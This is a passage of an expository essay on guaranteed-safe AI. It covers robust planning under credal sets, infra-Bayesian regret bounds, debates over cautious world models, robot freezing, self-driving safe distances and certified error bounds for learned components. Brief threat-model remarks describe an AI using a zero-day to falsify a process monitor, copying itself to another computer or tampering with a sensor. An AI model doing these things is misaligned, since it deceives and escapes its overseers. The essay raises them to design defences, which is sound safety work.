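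A model in which everyone on the pavement steps out with probability 0.03 fails this test, because the figure is wrong for both pedestrians. The formula gives each coarse state only one distribution, but the paper's general definition of a world model allows a set of them. If the set covers probabilities from 0.01 to 0.05, it includes the right distribution for either pedestrian. If the set includes the right distribution at every step, the highest probability of harm in the model is at least as high as the real probability over any number of steps.

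Proving soundness in this sense requires knowing f, the detailed dynamics. Engineers know f when the detailed system is a computer program or another formal model, but nobody knows it for a pedestrian. The claim that the range 0.01 to 0.05 covers everyone on the pavement therefore has to rest on evidence about pedestrians.

### Planning against the worst case

A *Markov decision process* is a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the controller's action. Planners usually solve it backwards with the Bellman equation. They work out how good each state is with one step left, use that to work out the same for two steps left, and so on.

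In a *robust* Markov decision process, each pair of state s and action a has a set of distributions, K(s, a), instead of one. The mathematics treats planning as a game against an opponent called "nature", who picks the worst distribution in the set. Kosoy points out that this opponent need not exist and is only a way to represent caution about the unknown part of the uncertainty.

Let Hₙ(s) be the lowest limit on the probability of harm that a controller can guarantee over the next n steps, starting from state s. The worst-case Bellman equation is

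Hₙ(s) = minₐ max_{P ∈ K(s, a)} Σ_{s′} P(s′) Hₙ₋₁(s′).

H₀ is 1 for states where the harm has happened and 0 for all others. Once the harm has happened, every later state records it. The controller picks the action with the smallest risk under the worst allowed distribution for that action. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the main theory in 2005, using rewards or costs instead of the probability of harm.

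In 2000, Robert Givan and colleagues studied an especially readable version, the *interval* Markov decision process. Each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability, so an auditor can dispute each limit separately. Suppose a car's next state is "clear" with probability 0.90 to 0.98, "braking" with probability 0.01 to 0.08, or "collision" with probability 0 to 0.02. The risk of a later collision is 0 from "clear" and 0.1 from "braking".

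The worst distribution starts with each state at its lower limit, which uses up 0.91 of the probability. The remaining 0.09 goes to the most dangerous states first. "Collision" gets 0.02, "braking" gets the other 0.07, which brings it to 0.08, and "clear" stays at 0.90. The worst-case risk is 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 2.8%.

The equation can work one step at a time because it assumes that the unknown probabilities can vary separately at each state, a condition called *rectangularity*. This can overstate the danger. Suppose a town's drivers give way with an unknown probability q. A car's risk of a crash is 0.02 × (1 − q) at the first junction, where the danger is drivers who don't give way, and 0.02 × q at the second, where the danger is drivers who stop unexpectedly to give way. If q is the same at both junctions, the total risk is about 2% whatever q is. If q can be 0 at the first junction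 and 1 at the second, the bound is about 4%. The higher bound is still valid, because letting q differ between junctions can only raise the worst case.

### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose that in each second a pedestrian steps out with probability p, and that a collision then follows with probability at most 0.02. If p is at most 0.05, the risk in one second is at most 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The Bellman equation gives H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001999. After ten seconds,

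H₁₀ = 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 1.0%.

The bound depends heavily on what the model assumes about p:

| Assumption about p | Highest risk in one second | Bound over ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.02 | 0.0004 | About 0.4% |
| Between 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.001 | About 1.0% |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | About 18% |

The street is equally dangerous in all three rows. If p is really 0.04 and the chance of a collision after a step is exactly 0.02, the true risk over ten seconds is 0.8%, so the 0.4% guarantee is false and the 1.0% guarantee is true. The 1.0% guarantee also holds if p changes every second, perhaps because the pedestrian reacts to the car, as long as p never rises above 0.05. In the last row, only the 0.02 keeps the bound below 100%. If nobody could defend that figure either, the bound would be 100% and guarantee nothing.

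Someone who knew nothing about p might prefer to treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and take the average. That gives a risk of about 9.4%, but the figure results from the decision to average, not from evidence about the street. If the pedestrian always stepped out and the collision figure was exactly 0.02, the true risk would be about twice as high.

The choice of assumption can change what the car does. Suppose it could take another street, where the risk is known to be 0.8%. A planner that assumes p = 0.02 will drive past the pedestrian, while one that uses the range will take the other street. But if the ranges are too wide, the planner can end up rejecting every useful route.

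### Why complete ignorance is hard to learn from

The usual way to update a credal set is to update each of its members separately by the ordinary rules of probability. If the model starts with every possible opinion about p, watching the kerb and updating this way does not narrow the range.

Suppose the pedestrian doesn't step out for 1,000 seconds. Many members of the set will move towards a low p. But the set also contains an opinion as strong as if the pedestrian had stepped out in every one of 99,000 earlier seconds. The new evidence lowers that member's probability of a step in the next second only to 99,000 / 100,000 = 99%. However long the record is, the set contains an opinion strong enough to outweigh it, so the upper probability never falls.

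Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* argues, for related reasons, that spreading belief over the whole range from 0 to 1 whenever there is no evidence can prevent learning from experience. To learn anything, then, a modeler has to exclude the opinions most resistant to evidence or make another assumption, such as that one second is much like the next. Methods that estimate bounds from data also need such assumptions.

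### What infra-Bayesianism adds

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and decision-making based on credal sets and more general objects. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020 in a series of posts collected on LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of precise hypotheses and shifts its belief towards those that predict well, but the usual guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be true. Infra-Bayesianism responds to this weakness.

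*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that it is unrealistic to assume one of a learner's hypotheses describes the physical world exactly, because such a description would be far too large for the learner to use. The problem is worse when the world contains people or other AI systems that are trying to predict the learner. If every hypothesis is false, a Bayesian learner can become very confident in a bad one.

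An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a partial description. In its simplest form, it assigns each action a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a robot that cleans and cooks around people. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot handles them. The hypothesis describes people's behaviour only as a set of distributions, and people may react unpredictably to the robot's earlier actions. The hypothesis is true as long as outcomes always follow some distribution in its sets. The learner still needs one true hypothesis, but a true partial description is much easier to find than a true complete one.

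Kosoy's 2024 thesis gives the example of a simplified city where an algorithm sets the traffic lights each day to reduce waiting. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of these trips is an unknown constant, which the algorithm can learn. The split between the two places depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves, so the model does not specify it.

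### Updating without abandoning a good plan

Updating each member of a credal set separately can also make a decision-maker abandon a good plan. In the urn, the cautious rule picks the bet on "any colour but red", which wins with probability 2/3. Suppose someone reveals that the marble isn't yellow. The bet now wins only if the marble is blue, and the updated chance of blue could be as low as 0. The bet on "any colour but blue" now wins only if the marble is red, and the updated chance of red is at least 1/3, so the rule recommends switching. But someone who plans from the start to switch on hearing this news is guaranteed only a 1/3 chance of winning, instead of the 2/3 they would have by keeping the original bet.

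The infra-Bayesian update prevents this. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains and implements it. Each member of the set has an extra number called an offset. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the update adds what the plan would have earned from them to the offset.

Both bets would have won on yellow, so both get an offset of y. The original bet is then worth b + y = 2/3 under every member of the set. The other is worth 1/3 + y, which could be as low as 1/3, so the decision-maker keeps the original bet. A final rescaling doesn't change this order. If the set has only one member, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

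### What the regret bounds guarantee

Let V\* be the best expected reward per round that a learner could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not what nature would choose. The learner's *regret* after T rounds is

regret = T × V\* − expected total reward.

If regret grows like √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks like 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller. When conditions are better than the worst case the hypothesis allows, the learner may earn more than V\*, but it isn't guaranteed to match the best fixed plan in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy note that for some robust decision processes, any learner's regret against that plan can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

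Kosoy proved in 2024 that regret of about √T is achievable for a large class of problems in which linear equations describe the credal sets, including the traffic lights. The "about" leaves out logarithmic factors, here and below. Appel and Kosoy developed a more general theory in 2025. For robust Markov decision processes whose sets the learner doesn't know in advance, they proved a bound of about

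H√(S³AT),

where H is now the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The previous bound grew like T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, although the other factors in the bounds also differ. Their algorithm could take far too long to run, and they leave open whether a fast one exists.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm with regret of about √T for the special case where the available actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball, meaning all points within a fixed distance of a centre. Kosoy and Pathak's first bound grew like T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

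The algorithm starts with a small set of average outcomes that it treats as possible. It repeats the action with the best worst case until the average result falls too far outside the set, then enlarges the set and chooses again. It needs to enlarge the set only about log T times. The algorithm is cautious because it plans for the worst outcome in its current set, but optimistic because it assumes the set is large enough. It therefore has to experience a worse outcome to learn that one is possible.

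Small changes can make the problem too hard for any fast algorithm, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. One is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Many ordinary models use this shape.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

These bounds are about average reward over many rounds or episodes, each of which gives the learner another chance, so an early disaster can disappear in the average. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple example of a *trap*, an action with irreversible consequences. In one possible world, a certain first move leads to permanent heaven and the alternative to permanent hell. In another, the outcomes are swapped. No learner can have low regret in both. The post calls traps a big open question for both classical and infra-Bayesian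 theory. This is a serious gap for AI safety because the worst harms are irreversible.

A learner can still avoid a danger that its model already includes. Aryal and colleagues tested this with a choice between two options, one of which usually earned more points. In risky worlds, that option sometimes lost the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agent started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated "safe" and "risky" as possibilities without assigning them probabilities.

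When 99% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent assumed 1%, its median regret was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When the Bayesian agent assumed the correct 99%, the two did equally well. When 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent correctly assumed this, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The mistaken 1% assumption was deliberately extreme, so the experiment mainly shows that the method works as intended on a tiny problem. The researchers also say their regret bounds are still linear, so the average shortfall need not shrink over time.

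### Theorems and hopes

The worst-case Bellman equation and the regret bounds are theorems, so anyone with a sound credal set, or a list of hypotheses that includes a true one, can rely on them. But Appel and Kosoy offer the robot only as a possible application and haven't modeled one.

A practical language for writing such models is still a goal. In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann wants a common foundation for many modelling languages that can handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and lists moving from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one way to widen what people can verify. ARIA's programme page lists a project led by Kosoy among the theory grants, which all aim to let people soundly over-approximate a wide range of applications. The intended output is a dissertation-length definition of the languages.

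Even if the theorists succeed, a language general enough for all these models can also express the ones that Kosoy and Pathak proved intractable.

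## When does a cautious model forbid too much to be useful?

An engineer who lets an AI system write software might want the small assurance that a screen always shows which Python programs are running on the computer. But the AI system's code could exploit a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, to make the screen show something false. A world model that covers the screen has to allow for this.

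Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised this example in a comment under Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which explains an early version of David Dalrymple's proposal. Roger asked whether the model would have to include every possible zero-day, or whether people would have to verify all of the computer's hardware and software. Either could be very expensive, but Dalrymple had estimated that the whole modelling project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

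A cautious model might avoid the expense by treating any unusual action as a possible exploit. Another commenter said the AI system would lose reward in training whenever the model couldn't confidently rule out an exploit, so it would learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. The system would also have to do its job, the commenter added, because a useless system could be safe too. Roger agreed that it is easier to show that one action exploits no flaw than to show that a computer has none, but doubted that anyone would soon build a reliable check that still allowed enough useful work.

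### Does caution make the model easier to build?

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, took up Roger's example in the comments on the 2024 paper about guaranteed safe AI. He thinks making the model cautious gains very little, because most of the work is still in making it predict well. A model that can't distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown flaw has to forbid all code. Distinguishing them requires very good predictions of what code does, which Greenblatt thinks takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system itself has.

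Joar Skalse, one of the paper's lead authors, replied that the model has to predict only the variables that matter to the safety specification, and only for outputs the AI system might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure without predicting its users' behaviour. Skalse expects the same approach to work for specifications such as "the AI system never copies itself to another computer" or "it never tampers with this sensor".

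Greenblatt also asked how anyone who is cautious over a million possible models could ever do anything. Skalse answered with the example of a building chosen at random from anywhere on Earth. Any particular floor plan may have a probability below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. Similarly, a million models can differ in nearly every respect and still all imply the fact a proof needs.

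Greenblatt replied that the relevant variables may depend on everything else. Whether the screen shows the truth could depend on a memory chip, a software update or an email that persuades an administrator to install something. Predicting only the safety variables might then be hardly easier than predicting everything, just as predicting only the lower-case text of scientific papers is hardly easier than predicting all of their text. Greenblatt added that engineers already have tools for bridges and protocols. A new kind of world model is valuable only if it allows proofs that those tools can't provide.

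Skalse gave the example of a detailed model of the human body, which people could use to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, and so check the work of an AI system that designs drugs. This example seems to support Greenblatt's argument more than Skalse's, because toxicity, though a single variable, depends on thousands of facts about cells, many of them still unknown.

Skalse has a better answer to the claim that the model must be nearly as intelligent as the AI system. The rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play, and you need only the rules to prove that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. Likewise, a model that contains the computer's exact code and the rules for running it doesn't have to list Roger's zero-days, because every flaw in that code already follows from the model. The difficulty is proving things about code that may be millions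 of lines long.

Greenblatt's argument also overlooks models that recognise only some of the safe code. The compiler for the programming language Rust rejects any program that it can't show to be free of certain memory errors, unless the programmer marks part of the program as an exception. It therefore rejects some harmless programs, but programmers can usually rewrite them to pass, and they have built a great deal of useful software this way. An AI system could rewrite its code in the same way. However, Rust's rules work because most useful programs can meet a simple condition that guarantees the absence of a particular kind of error. Nobody has found such a condition for guaranteeing that code will not mislead the person reading the screen.

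### Robots that freeze in crowds

Robots that move among people give some evidence about which side is right, because they have to act usefully on uncertain predictions of human behaviour. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot's surroundings become so complicated that its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops.

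Suppose a person is standing in the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide and can walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres a second. After t seconds, the person could be anywhere within 1.5t metres of the starting point. That region reaches both walls in under a second and a half. A robot that must stay out of every place the person could be can't plan a route past them, although in practice the two would pass each other easily. In a busy cafeteria, the regions for different people would overlap and cover the floor even sooner.

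*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that more precise predictions, which several research groups have tried, aren't enough to prevent freezing. A robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person will walk. If a group is walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap between their paths, so the robot has to go all the way round them, even if they would have let it through. Going round can also be dangerous. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

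The predictions leave out the fact that people make room. Trautman's model therefore predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's:

p(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × p(person 2's path) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each p is a separate prediction for one person or the robot. The factor ψ is near 1 if the paths stay apart and near 0 if any two come too close.

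For example, suppose two people are walking side by side towards the robot, and each would step aside 10% of the time if the robot weren't there. Separate predictions give a 1% chance that both do, so going straight ahead looks reckless. Now let ψ be 1 when all the paths are clear and 0.001 when there would be a collision. If the robot goes straight ahead, the chance that both people step aside becomes

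0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

Trautman tested two versions of the cooperative model in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during its busiest hours, with overhead cameras tracking the diners. The 488 runs also included other planners and people steering the robot by remote control. The better cooperative version, which allowed for each person having several possible destinations, performed about as well as the human operators in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. An advanced planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this version and twice as often as the simpler cooperative one. A widely used method that reacts to people without modelling cooperation was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

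Later work reduced freezing without eliminating it. *Frozone* (2020) describes a robot that tracks pedestrians with an ordinary camera, predicts where it might get stuck, and turns away early. It froze less often than competing methods in difficult tests with a single pedestrian who started close by and walked at 1 metre a second. But its designers concluded that no robot of this kind can avoid freezing altogether unless people cooperate. In another test, a faster version of the cooperative model ran in nearly real time on a laptop and was about as safe and efficient as the pedestrians in recorded crowds. That is weaker evidence than the cafeteria trial, because people in a recording can't react to a robot.

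Greenblatt is right, then, that caution doesn't remove the need to understand people. People can also block a robot's view of the landmarks it uses to locate itself (*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, 2018). But the improvement in the cafeteria came mainly from one readable assumption, that people and robots avoid colliding with each other, and didn't require anything close to a complete model of the diners.

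That assumption is useful because it rules out some of the things a person might do, so the robot is no longer guaranteed to be safe against all of them. The 91% in the example depends on the 0.001 figure, and someone looking at a phone may not step aside at all. Trautman's trial measured how often robots behaved unsafely in one cafeteria, which is valuable to know but doesn't prove that they are safe.

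### A safe distance between cars

Self-driving cars face the same problem at higher speeds. A car with traffic on every side can't avoid a neighbour that swerves into it, so a specification of "no collisions, whatever anyone does" would forbid driving altogether. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a weaker requirement called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. A car that follows RSS may be involved in a collision, but it should never be to blame for one.

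Five rules define what blame means. A car must keep a safe distance from the car in front, and must not cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way when another driver fails to give it. It must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid a collision whenever it can do so without causing another. RSS turns these into formulas. The minimum distance behind another car is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B),

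or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean the following:

- v is the speed of the car behind, and u is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the time the car behind takes to respond.
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- b is the weakest braking it will then manage.
- B is the hardest the car in front might brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour). The car behind takes 1 second to respond and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that second. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the car behind covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres before it starts to brake and is then moving at 23 metres a second. It needs another 23² / 8 = 66.1 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The gap must be at least 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres.

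The table shows how the gap changes with the assumptions. It also gives the maximum number of cars one lane could carry per hour if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly that gap.

| Braking of the car behind | Braking of the car in front | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 m/s² | At most 8 m/s² | 62.6 m | About 1,070 |
| At least 6 m/s² | At most 8 m/s² | 40.6 m | About 1,580 |
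| At least 4 m/s² | At most 10 m/s² | 67.6 m | About 990 |
| At least 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 87.6 m | About 780 |

This supports Skalse's side of the dispute. The formula works whether the driver in front brakes because of a dog, a phone call or a heart attack. Even if the car in front could stop dead, the gap would grow by only 25 metres. Knowing more about the self-driving car's own brakes would shorten the gap by 22 metres, and engineers can measure those brakes without studying anyone's behaviour.

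The rule also means the car doesn't have to predict the whole journey. It only has to show that, if it carries on for another moment, braking would still prevent a collision. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a general version, in which a powerful controller may act freely as long as a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. The verifier may then need to look only a couple of time steps ahead. This works only if the backup is itself safe. Braking to a halt usually is, but a robot that stops in the middle of a crowd can be an obstacle.

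### Assumptions that drivers break

On a narrow two-way road, an oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line when the cars are only a few metres apart, and no response would be quick enough. A model that treated this as possible at any moment would forbid using the road. Physical limits don't rule out the swerve, so RSS has to assume that other drivers behave reasonably, which is a claim about people.

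IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in 2022, makes claims of this kind explicit. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of automated driving systems should consider in a range of common situations, such as how fast those users might travel and how hard they might brake. It leaves the numerical values open, so a regulator can ask a company which values it chose and why, which is the sort of audit that guaranteed safe AI needs.

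Drivers break many convenient assumptions. Britain's Department for Transport found that in free-flowing traffic in 2023, more than four in ten cars exceeded the speed limit on motorways, and a similar share did so on roads with a 30 mph limit. A self-driving car that edges out of a side street assuming that hidden traffic obeys the limit will often be wrong. Assuming a higher speed would be much safer, but the car would have to wait longer.

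Human drivers don't keep the distances in the table either. A busy motorway lane can carry around 2,000 cars an hour. At 20 metres a second, that is one car every 36 metres, with an average gap of about 31 metres between cars. At least half the gaps must then be shorter than 62.6 metres, so the driver behind a self-driving car will often be too close to stop in time under the same assumptions. Under RSS, that driver would be at fault for the crash, but the self-driving car's passengers would still be hurt.

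Even the limit of 8 m/s² is a little optimistic. Many modern cars can stop from 100 kilometres an hour in less than 40 metres on a dry road, which means braking at more than 9.6 m/s² on average. Drivers rarely brake that hard except in emergencies, when the gap matters most. Raising the limit to 10 m/s² adds just 5 metres to the gap, so there is little reason not to. Allowing for an instant stop, as when the car in front hits a stationary lorry, adds another 20 metres. A company might reasonably refuse that, because other drivers would keep moving into such a long gap, but it would then have to accept a small risk that its proof doesn't cover.

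### When people average out

For Ammann, the boundary of the approach depends on whether individual differences average out, as they often do on an electricity grid.

Take 10,000 households, each with a kettle that uses 3 kilowatts. If the model allows each household to do anything, the grid must be ready for all the kettles at once, which would take 30 megawatts. Now suppose that at any given moment each household has a 10% chance of using its kettle, independently of the others. The expected number in use is 1,000. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the share of households exceeds its expected value by t or more:

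probability ≤ exp(−2nt²),

where n is the number of households. For 1,200 kettles or more, t is 0.02, so the probability is at most e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000. At any given moment, then, 3.6 megawatts will almost certainly be enough, less than an eighth of the worst case.

The bound requires only an upper limit on each household's probability, as with the credal set for a pedestrian at a kerb. It holds as long as each household's chance stays at or below 10% whatever the others are doing. But the grid operator can learn almost nothing about any one household from the same calculation.

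Relying on averages also fails when people act together. After England lost a World Cup semi-final to West Germany in 1990, British electricity demand jumped by about 2,800 megawatts as millions of viewers got up and many put the kettle on. Grid operators can prepare for football matches, but an AI system that gives all 10,000 households the same advice about when electricity is cheap could create an unscheduled surge. An auditor who relies on averages therefore also has to check that the AI system can't coordinate the people it serves.

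Ammann's boundary isn't quite in the right place, because RSS can bound how much one driver's actions change the distance between two cars. The bound doesn't depend on the driver's reasons, because physics limits how quickly a car can stop. Kolly and Segerie report a similar example from Dalrymple. Someone who knows nothing about music can protect people's hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. That rule permits almost all music, because hearing damage depends mainly on loudness. It wouldn't prevent lyrics from persuading a listener to do something harmful.

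In the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic predicted that a sufficiently cautious AI system would either do nothing or keep the world on whichever path did the least harm. Dalrymple agreed that the plan's most likely failure is a system that does nothing, but thought some ambitious tasks could avoid this. For example, robots could install solar panels under a specification that they don't hurt animals or permanently alter existing buildings, and they would talk to people only from a highly structured script.

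The script, like the volume limit, is there to replace an open-ended influence on people with something engineers can check. The critic asked what specification would let an AI system radically change someone's ideas without driving them insane. Dalrymple didn't offer one. Dalrymple thinks that until researchers solve the much harder problem of giving AI systems the right values, very capable ones should influence people's minds only through the results of tasks agreed in advance. That would rule out very capable general-purpose chatbots.

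## How can a learned component be given a certified error bound?

At 20 metres a second, a self-driving car that can rely on braking at 6 m/s² can safely follow 22 metres closer than one that can rely on only 4 m/s². How hard a car brakes depends on its tyres, its load and the road surface, and a neural network trained on past stops might predict this much better than a short formula could. If the network predicts 7 m/s² and is never wrong by more than 1, engineers can put 6 into the formula for the safe gap and allow the shorter distance. If it may be wrong by 3, they have to use 4 and keep the longer distance, so the network brings no benefit.

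In either case, auditors can check the network's *error envelope* without reading the network itself. An error envelope is a stated limit on how far a component may be from the truth, with the conditions under which the limit holds. Readable equations describe what people know, such as the physics of stopping, and the learned part supplies the rest. The verifier works with the equations and allows for any error inside the envelope. Auditors can then ask, for example, whether the limit of 1 still holds on ice.

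In symbols, a grey-box model of this kind is

next state = h(state, action) + g(state, action),

where h is the known equations and g is whatever they get wrong. A learning method produces an estimate ĝ, and the envelope is a number E such that |g − ĝ| ≤ E. The controller in *Neural Barriers* (2026), for instance, adds a neural correction to known equations and must stay safe even under the worst error that its envelope allows.

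Adding a learned component with an error bound E partly answers the objection that a search limited to readable models stops improving. More data and computation can shrink E, and a smaller E lets the system do more, while people still read only the equations and the envelope. But if E is smaller than the actual error, the guarantee is false, so the guarantee depends on how E is obtained.

### Checking every point in a region

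An engineer can test a network at a million points and still miss a bad one between them. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, describe a way to prove a bound for every point. They start with known equations f that are hard to verify, and train a small network N to imitate them. A second program, the certifier, then searches the whole region of interest for a point where

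|f(x) − N(x)| > ε.

If the search finds a point where the network N differs from f by more than ε, the network trains again with that point added to its data. If the search proves that no such point exists, every path that f can take is also a path of N(x) + d, where d may be any disturbance no larger than ε. A proof that N(x) + d is safe therefore also proves that f is safe.

Replacing known equations with a network can make a system easier to verify, because these networks consist of flat pieces joined together and good tools exist for verifying systems of this kind. Abate and colleagues verified six small models this way. Flow\*, an established tool that works on the equations directly, verified only two of them, though it was faster on both.

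Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) made the search much faster in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*. Their program cuts the region into boxes and replaces the curve in each box with a tangent plus a range for the remainder. For the curve x², in a box that extends r either side of its centre, the remainder lies between 0 and r², so halving the box's width cuts the range to a quarter. The program splits a box only where the range is still too wide to show whether the error bound holds.

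One test shows why a low average error isn't enough. A network predicted the next 50 states of a simple system with a mean squared error of 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045. The tolerance was more than twice that, at 0.1, but the program still found 29 cases where the error exceeded it. The program also certified 99.03% of the region, so an engineer could restrict the system to the certified part.

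These bounds are the strongest available because they are theorems that hold with certainty, not just with high probability. However, they only bound a network's error relative to another model. Mathiesen and colleagues need only upper and lower limits on f, but someone still has to supply those limits. If the equations for the brakes are wrong, a network that is provably close to them can be just as wrong about the car.

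### Assuming that the unknown part is smooth

When g is the difference between a formula and a real machine, engineers have measurements of it but no equation. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical method that turns such measurements into a prediction μ(z) for every situation z, along with an uncertainty σ(z) that grows with distance from the data. The envelope is

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z) for every z, with probability at least 1 − δ.

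The words "for every z" matter because the controller chooses where the system goes next. A bound that held with 95% probability at each point separately could still fail somewhere almost every time. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) shows how to build envelopes like this into an abstract model that existing verification tools can check.

Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, used a Gaussian process to help control a simulated pendulum near its upright position. The known equations were simplified and used a mass of 149 grams instead of 150, and the Gaussian process learned the difference. The controller deliberately visited states where the model was uncertain, while staying within its limits. Under their theorem, the probability that it never exceeds those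 limits is at least 1 − nδ, where n is the number of state variables. With two variables and a δ of 5%, that is at least 90%.

The factor β depends partly on a number B, which bounds the norm of g in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a combined measure of g's size and roughness. To find B, Jagdt and colleagues used noise-free samples of the same difference that the controller was supposed to learn. Such samples are easy to get in a simulation but not available for a real pendulum.

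Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, consider this a serious obstacle. They know of no way to derive a reliable B from what engineers normally know about a machine, and their experiments produced significant safety violations when B was too low. Most software for one popular family of methods sets β to 2 or some other constant instead of calculating it, which loses the guarantee. But guessing a very high B can make the envelope so wide that the algorithm never tries anything new, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains.

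Later papers address both difficulties. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents a method, with a safety proof, that deliberately overestimates B from data. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) derives tighter envelopes by separating the error due to missing data from the error due to noise. It also covers many more kinds of noise, but still takes B as given.

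Fiedler and colleagues prefer to limit the *Lipschitz constant*, the steepest slope a function can have, because people can discuss whether the limit is plausible. Suppose a test at 10°C measures braking at 7.0 m/s², the measurement is off by at most 0.1, and braking strength changes by at most 0.05 per degree. Braking at 4°C must then be within 0.1 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.4 m/s² of 7.0. A brake engineer can judge whether 0.05 is plausible, and would object that it fails near 0°C, where a wet road can freeze and grip can drop suddenly. It is hard to see how anyone could make a similar judgement about the B of 20 that Jagdt and colleagues used for the pendulum.

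### Estimating the envelope from random samples

Some of what the equations leave out is random, like gusts of wind. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) assumes that engineers know the equations of motion, which must be linear, but not the distribution of the disturbances. The method divides the possible states into regions and uses samples of the disturbance to bound the probability of moving from each region to every other. These bounds define an interval Markov decision process, which a planner can solve for the worst case.

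In one example, a satellite has to dock with another while avoiding a third. From 3,200 samples, the method guaranteed with 95% confidence that docking would succeed at least 56% of the time. This means there was at most a 5% chance of drawing samples so unrepresentative that the 56% guarantee would be false. In simulations, docking succeeded 74% of the time.

The 95% confidence must hold for about 6.4 million possible intervals at once, so each one may fail with a probability of only 8 in a billion. If something never happens in 3,200 samples, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below 0.09%. Lowering the allowed chance of error from 5% to 8 in a billion raises that limit only to 0.58%.

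Badings and colleagues also simulated a drone in strong turbulence and compared their intervals with the usual shortcut of treating observed frequencies as exact probabilities. The shortcut predicted much higher success rates than the drone achieved, while the guarantees from the intervals held.

The method needs the disturbances to keep the same distribution over time. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that guarantees of this type typically require independent samples from one unchanging source. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) replaces the system's equations with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the auditor again has to ask how steep the unknown function can be. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) offers one version that uses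 the equations and another that uses the Lipschitz bound. *DARSY* (2026) presents a general software tool for such methods, which its developers say is the first.

### Widening the model until it contains the records

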